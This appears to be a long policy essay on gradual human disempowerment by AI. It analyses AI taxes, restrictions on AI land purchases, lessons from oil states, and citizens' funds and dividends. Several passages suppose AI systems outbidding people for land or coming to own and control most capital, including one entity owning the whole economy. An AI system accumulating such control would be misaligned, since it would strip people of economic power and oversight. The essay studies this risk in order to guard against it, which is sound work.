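Land would be a good market to restrict first, since people can't do without it and AI systems could outbid them for it. Many countries already register every land sale, and in Germany a notary must record the contract, so requiring a named human buyer would add little delay to a purchase that already takes weeks. The notary couldn't tell whether that person or an AI system had chosen the plot. But if each person could buy at most ten plots a year, including through companies they control, an AI system trying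 to buy 10,000 plots in a year would need 1,000 people willing to put their names in the register.

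## Taxing AI-generated revenue: the tax base, the rates and collection

Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing "AI-generated revenues", which would let AI systems keep working and trading while taking part of the proceeds for people. A tax office would first have to work out which revenue AI generated.

### How much of a sale the AI earned

Suppose a design studio sells an advertising campaign for $10,000, after paying its designers $4,000 and an AI company $200. Without AI, the designers could have made a plainer campaign worth $3,000. Without the designers, the AI would have made nothing anyone would buy.

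A tax office could split the $10,000 sale in proportion to cost. The AI accounts for $200 of the $4,200 spent, so its share is $476. But if the AI company cuts its price to $20, that share falls to about $50, although the AI does the same work. The office could instead count what the studio would lose without the AI, which is $7,000. By that method, however, the designers' share is the whole $10,000, and the shares add up to $17,000.

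The Shapley value, a method from economics, avoids this by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. The AI adds nothing if it comes first and $7,000 if it joins the designers, so its share is $3,500 and the designers' is $6,500. These shares add up to $10,000, but they depend on the price of a campaign that the studio never sold. If the studio told the tax office that its designers could have got $9,000 on their own, the AI's share would drop to $500, and nobody could disprove the claim.

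Accounting rules don't settle how to divide the revenue, because they record only what a firm pays and receives. The studio's books contain only the $10,000, the $4,000 and the $200. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, which would require the same division for the whole economy.

### What legislators would tax instead

Governments can tax something measurable that roughly tracks revenue from AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees for data centres to a wealth tax. Choosing among them is hard, and *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the proposals made in spring 2026 as extremely vague about what they would tax.

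Members of the US Congress have since made more specific proposals. The table draws on Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), and Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026).

| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | The value of tokens at 2%, or AI revenue at 3%, whichever yields more | Bill introduced in August |
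| Sen. Mark Kelly | AI firms' excess profits, AI usage, and digital advertising revenue | Bill introduced in September |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Half the shares of large AI companies, once | Bill introduced in June |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Data centres' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill introduced in August |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data centres' gross receipts, at a low single-digit rate | White paper in August |
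| Sen. Brian Schatz | AI companies' revenue, at progressive rates | Draft reported in March |

None of these had become law by autumn. Casar's bill went to two House committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), and PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, lists three co-sponsors. As of late September, the Kelly and Sanders bills had no co-sponsors. All the bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. On the opposing side, ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* is a model law for American states against taxes that single out AI.

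Some AI companies have asked for something similar to these bills. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax", in effect a tax on revenue, that would give the government perhaps 3 per cent of what an AI company earns when people use its models. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, offered to pay a 10 per cent token tax, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds, which would hold investments on citizens' behalf. By contrast, the International Monetary Fund advised against special taxes on AI in 2024 because it feared they would slow productivity, and recommended taxing capital income better.

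### AI companies' revenue

An AI company pays a revenue tax on its sales and passes some of the cost on to customers. Sales are much harder to hide than profits, but the tax is the same however much the company spent to make those sales.

A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from less profitable companies. On $100 million of revenue, a 5 per cent tax is $5 million. That is an eighth of the profit if the company makes $40 million before the tax, and all of it if the company makes $5 million. A company that loses money still owes the full amount. Michel (2026) raises this objection to Wyden's plan, which could take more than 100 per cent of a data centre's profit.

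A company's total tax also depends on whether it can deduct the revenue tax from its income before paying the US corporate income tax of 21 per cent. If the company earning $40 million can deduct it, it pays $5 million plus 21 per cent of the remaining $35 million, or $12.35 million in total. Schatz's draft would not allow the deduction, which would raise the total to $13.4 million. Under that rule, the company earning $5 million would owe $6.05 million, more than it earned.

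Supporters accept this harshness because a profit tax would currently collect little. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Casar argues in *The American Prospect* that a tax on AI use raises money even if employers dismiss workers before the AI companies make a profit.

A revenue tax also builds up when several taxed companies handle the same product. Suppose a data centre charges a model developer $60 million, the developer charges an app company $100 million, and the app company sells to the public for $130 million. A 5 per cent tax at each stage would total $14.5 million, or 11 per cent of the final price. A single company doing all three jobs would owe $6.5 million, so the tax favours companies already big enough to own the whole chain.

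The most common way to avoid the tax would probably be bundling. A software company can add an AI assistant to a $30 office subscription and declare that customers are paying for the spreadsheet. Casar's bill partly addresses this by setting the tax at 2 per cent of token value or 3 per cent of revenue, whichever is greater. The token calculation yields more only when the tokens are worth over one and a half times the revenue. A company that gave away $500 million worth of AI answers and earned its money from advertising would owe $10 million, even if it reported no AI sales.

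The tax rates in Casar's bill rise with unemployment once it passes 5 per cent. This ties revenue to need, but the starting rates would raise little compared with what supporters of human work might want to spend. Subsidising one million jobs could cost $55 billion a year where AI does the same work for a twelfth of a worker's cost. A 3 per cent tax would raise that much only if AI companies' taxable sales reached $1.8 trillion a year.

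### Splitting one firm into ten

Kulveit and colleagues want the tax to be progressive, but a company could reduce a progressive tax on revenue by splitting up. Suppose the rate is 1 per cent on a company's first $100 million of revenue, 5 per cent on the next $400 million, and 10 per cent on anything above $500 million. A company with $1 billion of revenue owes $1 million, $20 million and $50 million on the three slices, or $71 million in total. For a few thousand dollars, it could form nine more companies and divide the revenue equally among the ten. Each would then owe $1 million, and the total would fall to $10 million.

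The usual defence is to tax the separate companies as one. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders's Senate bill, borrows a rule from existing tax law that treats businesses under common control as a single taxpayer. This would prevent a company from gaining by splitting itself among its own subsidiaries. The rule works less well against nominal owners, such as the student paid to hold shares, because it depends on common ownership and there would be none on paper.

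Sanders's bill especially needs the rule because its full requirement takes effect at a single threshold instead of increasing gradually with revenue. A company with $199 million in AI receipts owes nothing, while one with $201 million must issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. A company near the threshold would have a strong reason to turn customers away or send them to an independent partner.

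A tax rate that rose with the profit margin would remove the incentive to split a company, since ten identical parts would each have the same margin as the original. But it would encourage AI companies to merge with low-margin businesses. Suppose an AI company that makes $40 million on $100 million of revenue, a margin of 40 per cent, buys a food wholesaler that makes $18 million on $900 million. The combined margin is 5.8 per cent, so the AI profit would be taxed at a lower rate.

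A tax that is progressive for companies isn't necessarily progressive for people. A huge company may belong largely to pension funds, while a small one may belong to a single billionaire. Taxing the owners according to their total income would fit the purpose better, but the tax authority would need to know who they are.

### Excess profits

An excess profits tax exempts a normal return on a company's investment and taxes any profit above it. If investors could earn 10 per cent elsewhere for the same risk, an AI company with $1 billion of capital needs to earn $100 million a year to keep them. If it earns $180 million, the excess is $80 million, and a 50 per cent tax takes $40 million.

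Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* why economists like this tax base. The excess, which they call rent, is by definition more than a company needed to make the investment worthwhile, so the company would still invest if the state took most of it. Rents may come from a monopoly or from owning something that nobody can reproduce, such as land, radio frequencies or a unique dataset.

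Monopoly profits are difficult to tax separately because the profits from a lucky investment look the same. Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million developing a model. Nine lose everything, and the tenth gets back $1.5 billion, so the group makes a profit of $500 million. A 50 per cent tax on the winner's $1.4 billion gain takes $700 million and turns the group's profit into a loss, so nobody who foresaw the tax would have paid for all ten attempts. The state could fix this by refunding half of the losers' $900 million, which would leave it with $250 million, or half of the group's profit. Korinek and Lockwood think it would be hard to treat gains and losses equally in practice, and voters might well object to sending $450 million to nine failed AI companies.

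Companies can also avoid the tax by paying their staff more, overstating their capital, or moving profit abroad, all of which reduce the taxable excess. Much of the gain from AI may never appear in an AI company's accounts. If competition keeps the price of AI low, the profit goes to the firms that use it to cut their wage bills.

### Tokens, kilobytes and electricity

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. AI companies already count tokens for billing, which seems to make them a convenient tax base, but each developer decides how to divide text into tokens. A developer could halve a per-token tax by redesigning its system so that each token covered twice as many letters. In an interview relayed in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar gives this sort of gaming as the reason for measuring revenue as well. Casar's own article suggests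 measuring computing power alongside the number of tokens.

A fixed charge per token would also grow relative to the price as prices fell. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 per cent when a million tokens cost $10, and 100 per cent when they cost $1. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, prices have recently fallen about two-hundredfold a year. The percentage tax in Casar's bill avoids this problem, but it requires a market price, and a company that uses its own model internally has none to report.

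Some models have no seller, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Under the bill described in Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company running such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An inspector would have to show that the company would otherwise have employed more people, which would be very hard if the company was growing and never hired them.

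Kelly's bill measures data instead. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill puts a price on computational processing but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Ten kilobytes hold several pages of plain text, while a short video may take up 5 megabytes, or 500 units. If an AI system spent an hour working out whether a company should close a factory and answered "yes", its output would be a tiny fraction of one unit.

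Electricity is easier to meter. Under Salinas's bill, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and pay $8.76 million. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. It would fall on any large data centre, including one that stores bank records or films. It would also shrink relative to AI's output as chips became more efficient.

If such a tax applies only to AI, companies can avoid it by staying below the threshold for what counts as AI use. A bill by Senator Mark Warner would end a tax break for AI data centres. It covers data centres used at least 20 per cent for AI, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours taxing all industries alike. An operator could spread AI work over many buildings to keep each one below 20 per cent.

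### Robots and the taxes on their human competitors

A robot tax charges firms for owning or installing machines that replace workers. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked Bloomberg Government what counts as one robot. A factory could reduce its count by joining ten mechanical arms to one controller. South Korea avoided this problem in 2017 because its measure, often called the first robot tax, reduced a tax credit for investment in automation instead of taxing robots.

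Software is harder to tax than a mechanical arm, which stays in one place. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, as Arbel and colleagues point out in their work on identifying them. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Taxation of Autonomous AI*, adds that robot taxes collect money from corporate owners, so they don't suit systems that no owner or user fully controls.

The economic case for robot taxes can hold even if robots are good for the economy. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model an economy with routine workers, whom robots can replace, and other workers, whom robots make more productive. An income tax can take from high earners, but they work less if it takes too much. A robot tax supports routine workers' wages by slowing their replacement. In their model, it is optimal to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer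 change occupation, are still working. Once they have retired, the best rate is zero, because younger people can choose other jobs.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also find that the best tax on robots is small. They derive a formula that uses estimates of how much robots change wages at different income levels, and for the United States it gives a tax of between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. They also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, because the tax is useful only to the extent that an additional robot increases inequality.

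Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo find a stronger case in the existing tax system. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), they estimate that American taxes took at least 25.5 per cent of the return to labour, but only about 5 per cent of the return to equipment and software after a 2017 reform. Suppose a worker would do a job for $50,000 after tax and a machine's owner would supply the machine for $55,000 after tax. If each tax is a simple share of what the employer pays, the worker costs about $67,100 and the machine about $57,900. The employer picks the machine, although the worker would cost less if neither were taxed.

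In "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculate that replacing the US tax system of the 2010s with the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4 per cent. No separate tax on automation would then be necessary. If Congress could make only smaller changes, a tax on automation would help, because automating the last few tasks saves firms very little money but still displaces people.

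These studies used data from before capable language models, and they assume an economy in which most people can still find work. They also evaluate a tax by how much people can consume and have to work, and leave out workers' influence over institutions. Anyone who accepts the gradual disempowerment thesis should therefore want a higher tax than these studies recommend, but nobody has estimated how much higher.

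### Whether to tax what businesses use

Most economists prefer not to tax what businesses use to make other things. Suppose a bakery can have its accounts done by a person for $1,000 or by an AI system for $900. A 20 per cent tax on AI raises the AI system's price to $1,080, so the bakery hires the person. The government collects nothing from the AI tax, and the accounts cost $100 more than they would have without it. A tax on bread would have raised money without changing how the bakery does its accounts. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that taxes on AI's chips, power and data centres accumulate through later stages of production, as in the example of the data centre, the developer and the app company.

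Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this in 1971. Their result assumes that the government can freely set taxes on everything people buy and sell, and that no pure profit goes untaxed. It can fail when the government has no better way to help the people whose wages fall, as in the models of robot taxes. It also fails if using the input harms a third party who gets no compensation. The result matters less to someone who wants people to keep doing the accounts and accepts the extra $100 cost.

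Korinek and Lockwood apply the result to an economy in which people earn little from work but still do nearly all the consuming. They would tax tokens bought by households and exempt businesses. Casar, by contrast, wants higher rates for AI used by big corporations than for individual users. If the purpose is revenue, Korinek and Lockwood have the better argument, since the corporation's customers will pay tax on its products anyway. But a student would pay their tax for help with an essay, while a bank replacing 5,000 clerks with AI would not, so the tax would not slow the replacement of people.

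They accept that taxes can also steer invention towards tools that help workers. This works only while labour still has economic value. Once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, little valuable work remains for those tools to support.

### Capital income, and capital that AI systems control

A general tax on capital income covers profits, dividends, interest and gains from selling assets. It applies to all kinds of owners and avoids the attribution problem, because it taxes profit the same way whether a robot or a shop made it. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution prefer this to a special AI tax, which they expect would slow adoption without raising much revenue.

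US taxes on corporate profits and capital gains miss a lot of income. Ramzanali counts $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell much of the infrastructure for AI. Shareholders generally owe nothing on a gain until they sell, and if they keep the shares until they die, their heirs never pay income tax on that gain. A founder can live for decades on money borrowed against the shares. A higher rate would do little about this unless Congress also taxed gains as they arise or when they pass to heirs. According to Leddy, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy suggests such a change.

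Taxing all capital income also discourages saving, so Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxes on consumption while people are still the main consumers. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25 per cent sales tax, $125 buys goods worth $100, so the tax takes a fifth of everyone's spending power, including people who live on AI shares and have never earned a wage. But the tax doesn't reach wealth that nobody spends. Someone with $100 billion who spends $100 million a year, including tax, would pay $20 million a year, or 0.02 per cent of the fortune.

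That gap becomes the main problem if AI systems come to own or control most capital and reinvest what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which one AI entity owns everything and people live entirely on what the state takes from it. Each year the state must decide how much of the capital to take and how much to leave to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent.

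Suppose the entity starts with 100 units of capital and, after a year's production and its own spending, has 120. A 4 per cent tax gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2 to grow. A 20 per cent tax gives them 24 but leaves only 96, so the capital shrinks every year. By the tenth year, the lower tax brings in more annually than the higher one. Under different assumptions, in which people care more about a steady income over time, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent.

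The model shows how much the right tax depends on who controls the capital. Taxes on computing power and robots waste resources in an economy of human consumers, but they become the main way for people to get anything when an entity that isn't human owns the whole economy. The model also assumes that a government can still collect taxes from that entity. The government would depend on it for all its revenue, and it's hard to see what would make the entity pay.

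### Collecting across borders

A German insurer may buy an AI model from an American company's Irish subsidiary and run it in a Norwegian data centre. Traditional rules let a country tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a fixed place of business there. Germany can therefore tax the insurer's profit, but perhaps none of what the AI company earns from the insurer.

Even a local subsidiary may report little profit. Suppose one sells $100 million of AI services and has $60 million of real costs, in a country that taxes profit at 25 per cent. It would owe $10 million in tax. But if it also pays $35 million for the use of the model to a sister company in a country with a 5 per cent rate, its profit falls to $5 million. It then owes $1.25 million, the sister company owes $1.75 million, and the group has saved $7 million. The law requires related companies to charge each other what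 unrelated companies would pay, but nobody knows that price for a model the group has never sold to an outsider.

The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021, limits the saving. It applies to groups with at least €750 million of yearly revenue and tops up their tax to 15 per cent in each country, after an allowance for local staff and buildings. Without that allowance, the sister company's tax bill rises from $1.75 million to $5.25 million, so the group loses half of its saving. But the low-tax country may collect the top-up, and the country where the customers live gets none of it.

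If a low-tax country doesn't collect the minimum tax on profits, the rules let other governments collect it. But in January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from that part of the rules. These groups still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits made within its borders, and the United States taxes their foreign profits at its own, somewhat lower minimum rate. Since most of the leading AI companies outside China are American, the exemption covers much of the industry. The minimum tax also raises no revenue from companies that don't make a profit.

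Payments between sister companies don't reduce a revenue tax, because 5 per cent of $100 million is $5 million however the group divides its profit. Several countries already tax some digital revenue this way. Britain's tax, introduced in 2020 before the release of ChatGPT, takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The United States regards such taxes as an attack on its companies, and Canada dropped its own in June 2025 to keep trade talks going. A United Nations committee is negotiating a treaty that would include rules on taxing cross-border services, and the text is due in 2027.

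A tax that falls only on domestic providers could also drive business abroad. The AI Daily Brief lists the objection that American businesses would switch to foreign providers, and Leddy reports a Tax Foundation warning that ending tax breaks for data centres could drive investment overseas. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge at the point of sale. If the customer's location determined which country collected it, providers could not lower the tax by moving their servers. The European Union's value-added tax already works this way. Foreign companies that sell digital services to households there must charge the rate of the customer's country.

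Businesses cooperate with value-added tax largely because they can reclaim the tax on their purchases, so they have no reason to hide those purchases. A token tax meant to make replacing workers more expensive couldn't offer that refund, so businesses would have a reason to avoid it. For example, an insurer that bought €20 million of AI services a year could avoid €1 million in tax at a 5 per cent rate by buying them through a branch in an untaxed country, which would more than pay for a small office there.

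## How dependence on AI taxes could change the state

A government that succeeds in taxing AI may come to need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues warn of this, but they don't refer to the warning when they recommend the tax later in the same paper.

### From taxpayers to recipients

The warning applies the idea of implicit alignment to public revenue. Even tax collection relies largely on people paying voluntarily. If AI systems do most of the work and inventing, most of the revenue will come from them, and the government may gain more by looking after data centres than schools. It would also lose less by restricting civil liberties or ignoring voters, who would no longer contribute much that they could withhold.

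The paper then describes "shifted burdens". When people lose their wages, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and hand out the money. People then rely on the state to solve an economic problem just when it has less reason to serve them. This also reverses the state's old dependence on its citizens, because the state now has economic leverage over them.

Suppose 10 million workers each earn €40,000 a year and pay 30 per cent of it in tax, which gives the state €10 billion a month. If a tenth of them strike, the state loses €1 billion for every month they stay out. After full automation, AI companies pay the same €10 billion a month, and the state gives each former worker €500 a month. The former workers can no longer reduce the state's revenue by striking, and the state can withhold €5 billion from them by paying a month late.

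Automation causes most of this change, even without a new tax, because taxes on wages disappear when wages do. A government that declined to tax AI would run short of money, and people without savings would depend on the charity of whoever owned the AI companies. The recommendation to tax AI is therefore compatible with the warning about depending on those taxes, but much depends on who controls the money after it is collected and before it reaches people's accounts.

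### The evidence from oil states

Kulveit and colleagues support their warning with the example of rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a source such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. The *Intelligence Curse* essays are named after the related idea of a "resource curse".

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion and each country's earlier regime, Ross estimated that oil lowered the score of a heavily reliant state, such as Angola or Kuwait, by about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

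Taxation seems to explain only part of oil's effect on democracy. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and sales, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. Higher taxes went with more democracy, but the link faded within two or three years. Ross also found some support for two other explanations, that oil money pays for patronage and that it pays for soldiers. The tax measure is a poor guide to AI, however, because it combines taxes on company profits with taxes on people, so a tax on AI profits would count as the kind of revenue that accompanies democracy.

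Exports of food and other crops had no antidemocratic effect in Ross's data. The rentier theory could explain this because farming brings governments less money than oil. Implicit alignment could also explain it because farming employs many more people than oil, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries might differ from others in lasting ways that comparisons between countries miss. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with its own past. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they saw signs of a curse in eight, of a blessing in 19 and no clear pattern in 26. Ross's own result had been vulnerable to this objection. He reported in a footnote to his 2001 article that oil lost its statistical significance in a test that allowed for permanent differences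 between countries.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often. Haber and Menaldo missed this difference partly because they looked at whether oil countries had grown more democratic, which they had, but not whether other countries had moved further.

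Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Foreign companies had previously kept much of the profit from oil, but according to one study Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, likewise found that the resource curse is tied more closely to government revenue than to income from resources, and they blame poor revenue data for much of the earlier disagreement. These findings complicate the case for taxing AI, because such a tax would also move profits from companies to the treasury. But the oil countries had been no more likely than their neighbours to become democratic when companies controlled the oil.

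Oil's effect on democracy is real but fairly modest. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the existing studies and found a negative association that varied considerably between regions and institutions. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within the oil-producing countries after 1984. They cite other studies finding that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on existing democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. There is therefore much better evidence that oil revenue protects autocrats than that it turns democracies into autocracies.

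### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway exports a lot of oil and gas and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Douglas lists "Norway as a non-rentier state" among the cases that gradual disempowerment researchers should study.

Timing is probably the main explanation. Norway had a constitution from 1814 and universal suffrage from 1913, but companies found its first big oil field only in 1969. In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared countries' levels of democracy before and after their largest oil discoveries with an estimate of what those levels would have been without the discoveries. Democracy ended up 8 per cent lower on average, but it didn't change significantly in countries such as India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic.

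Norway also puts its government's oil income into a fund worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per person. Under a rule that the parties adopted in 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected yearly return, now set at 3 per cent. The rule keeps ministers from buying support with a sudden windfall. Money from the fund covers about a quarter of the budget, and most of the remainder comes from taxes on the rest of the economy. Norwegians still work, pay high taxes and staff the police, so their government depends on them much as Denmark's depends on Danes.

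Widespread automation would remove the last of these protections and leave the other two. Norway therefore shows that an old democracy can handle easy money while it still needs its people. This is encouraging for the early stages of automation, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody worked.

### How AI revenue would differ from oil

Oil usually adds to what people earn. When a country finds oil, its teachers and shopkeepers keep their jobs and go on paying tax, unless the government decides it can do without the money. AI that replaces workers brings in revenue from AI companies but eliminates wages that the government would have taxed. Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxes on labour, the main source of revenue in rich countries, may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. A government could thus become dependent on AI companies for revenue without ever choosing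 to stop taxing its citizens.

Unlike oil fields, AI companies can also move, so a government that depends on their taxes has to please them. In a 1985 paper, Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued that European rulers had granted representation mainly to people who could move their wealth out of reach. If they are right, a state funded by AI might remain very responsive, but to the companies that could move their servers abroad.

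*Declining oil production leads to more democratic governments* reports that democracy scores rose in 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Nobody expects AI revenue to decline in the same way, so citizens couldn't count on the government eventually needing them again.

A more reassuring difference is that oil states sell mostly to foreigners, whereas an AI company in a large country sells partly to local households and to businesses that serve them. The tax base would still depend on people having money to spend, at least until AI companies earned most of their revenue from one another. But smaller countries may have no leading AI companies, and might depend on aid from countries that do.

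Oil states also still need human soldiers, which a state with automated security forces would not. The oil comparison therefore probably understates the danger at full automation, even if it overstates the danger to established democracies before then.

### Davidson and Kulveit on taxation

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that taxation can largely solve the economic problem. If AI systems earned substantial wages, people could "easily" tax them at more than 50 per cent and share the proceeds. Kulveit replies that this makes the state "a more load-bearing component of the system", because people would rely on it to collect the tax and enforce their property rights.

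Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property and contracts already depend on it completely, but accepted that it would where people needed tax money to live on. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses their income may starve. Davidson is right that a collapse of the state would already ruin nearly everyone today. The commenter's answer concerns a smaller and more likely event, in which the state keeps working but treats some people badly. Wages limit the damage then, because they come from thousands of employers that don't all follow the government's wishes.

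Kulveit also argued that a state can collect money in people's name without giving them any control over it. The example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which descends from customs collectors of about the 13th century. Early monarchs had a large say in what the collectors charged and could spend the money, but today's monarch has practically no say in either. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers gradually, since Parliament's side fought a war against Charles I and beheaded him. That is a fair criticism of the history, but it doesn't show that collecting taxes in someone's name gives that person power.

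Since 1760, British monarchs have given up the income from the Crown's lands in return for an allowance, which is now calculated by a formula based on the profits of the Crown Estate. When offshore wind farms sharply increased those profits, the government cut the monarchy's rate from 25 to 12 per cent, starting in 2024. The payment still rose from £86 million to £132 million the following year. Relative disempowerment would look roughly like this for a citizen on an AI dividend, who would get richer every year while others decided how large a share to allow.

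### A dividend paid by formula

Alaska has the best-known dividend of this kind. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976, a year before the main pipeline opened, to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received an equal yearly payment. A statutory formula sets the payment at about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980, so most residents received money from the state government without paying it income tax.

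Alaska's dividend gave many voters a reason to defend it. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. But in 2016, with oil prices low and the budget in deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the formula gave residents no right to payment unless the legislature voted for the money. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, yet legislators kept paying less. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

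Votes alone protected Alaska's dividend formula for 34 years. Then a governor and a majority of legislators overrode it, even though Alaskans still had jobs and could move to another state. People who lived entirely on an AI dividend would have much more reason to fight a cut, but voting would be their only way to do so. A drafter should at least make the payment automatic, so that legislators have to act openly to stop it.

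### A constitutionally protected fund

The principal of Alaska's fund has proved safer than the dividend. To spend it, the state would have to amend its constitution, which takes two-thirds of each house and a majority of voters. The referendum gives citizens a veto that doesn't depend on their wages. (Norway's fund has less legal protection, since an ordinary parliamentary majority can change both the law that governs it and the spending rule.)

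A two-thirds requirement without a referendum can be a weak safeguard. In 2010 Hungary's governing parties won more than two-thirds of the seats with about 53 per cent of the vote, and the next year they passed a new constitution without holding a referendum. Even a referendum protects people only if officials count the votes honestly and the government obeys the courts.

A country could also keep the fund's assets abroad, with foreign trustees who had to pay citizens directly if the country's government abolished elections. Norway already invests its whole fund outside the country. But citizens would then have to rely on foreign governments. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, and they might someday freeze a citizens' fund too.

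### Wide ownership of AI capital

Davidson suggests avoiding yearly transfers. The state would use AI taxes to give everyone some money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that the state didn't have to renew every year.

At a return of 4 per cent, a person needs $500,000 of capital to receive $20,000 a year. Providing that much capital to 340 million Americans would take $170 trillion, about as much as American households now own in total. A tax raising $55 billion a year would add only about $160 to each person's account annually, so the plan requires either decades of saving or an economy that AI has already made far richer. Each new generation would also need its own capital, through inheritance or another round of taxes.

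The ban on spending the capital matters because people who need cash will sell. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs for very little, which helped a few buyers gain control of valuable firms. But a legislature can lift such a ban, and the owners may ask it to. During the pandemic, Chile's congress let workers withdraw up to a tenth of their pension savings on each of three occasions, and they took out about $50 billion.

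Governments can also take the accounts. Hungary did so without formally confiscating them. In late 2010 its government announced that people who kept their private pension accounts would earn no further state pension, and about 97 per cent of some three million savers moved their money to the state. These savers still had wages and votes, but that was not enough to protect their accounts. Individual accounts have an advantage over a dividend, because a government has to act against millions of named owners instead of leaving a payment out of the budget. They also spread investment decisions more widely than a single fund would.

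All three designs are best started while people can still strike, withhold taxes and refuse to carry out orders. Alaskans protected their fund before most of the oil money arrived, and Norwegians had secured their democracy long before their own oil money came. A legislature could begin with a small tax and small accounts, since at first the amounts matter less than the rules about who may change the tax and accounts. If it waited until most people lived on the payments, they would be asking for protection from a government that no longer needed them.

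## Measuring AI influence, detecting evasion and coordinating between countries

To act before that point, a legislature would have to know how much influence people had already lost. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this in the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would measure labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. For politics, they would measure how complex legislation is, since people can't easily contest laws they don't understand.

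### What statisticians could count now

Of these indicators, labour's share of GDP has the longest record. In the United States it has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, so a fall to 40 per cent would be easy to notice. But it measures pay rather than influence, so a manager who approves whatever an AI system recommends adds as much to it as one who makes the decisions. So does an employee whom a firm keeps because the state pays it to.

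AI's share of GDP is hard to calculate for the same reason that AI-generated revenue is hard to tax. AI companies' sales are a poor substitute measure because they depend on prices. If AI did ten times as much work at a twentieth of the price, those sales would halve.

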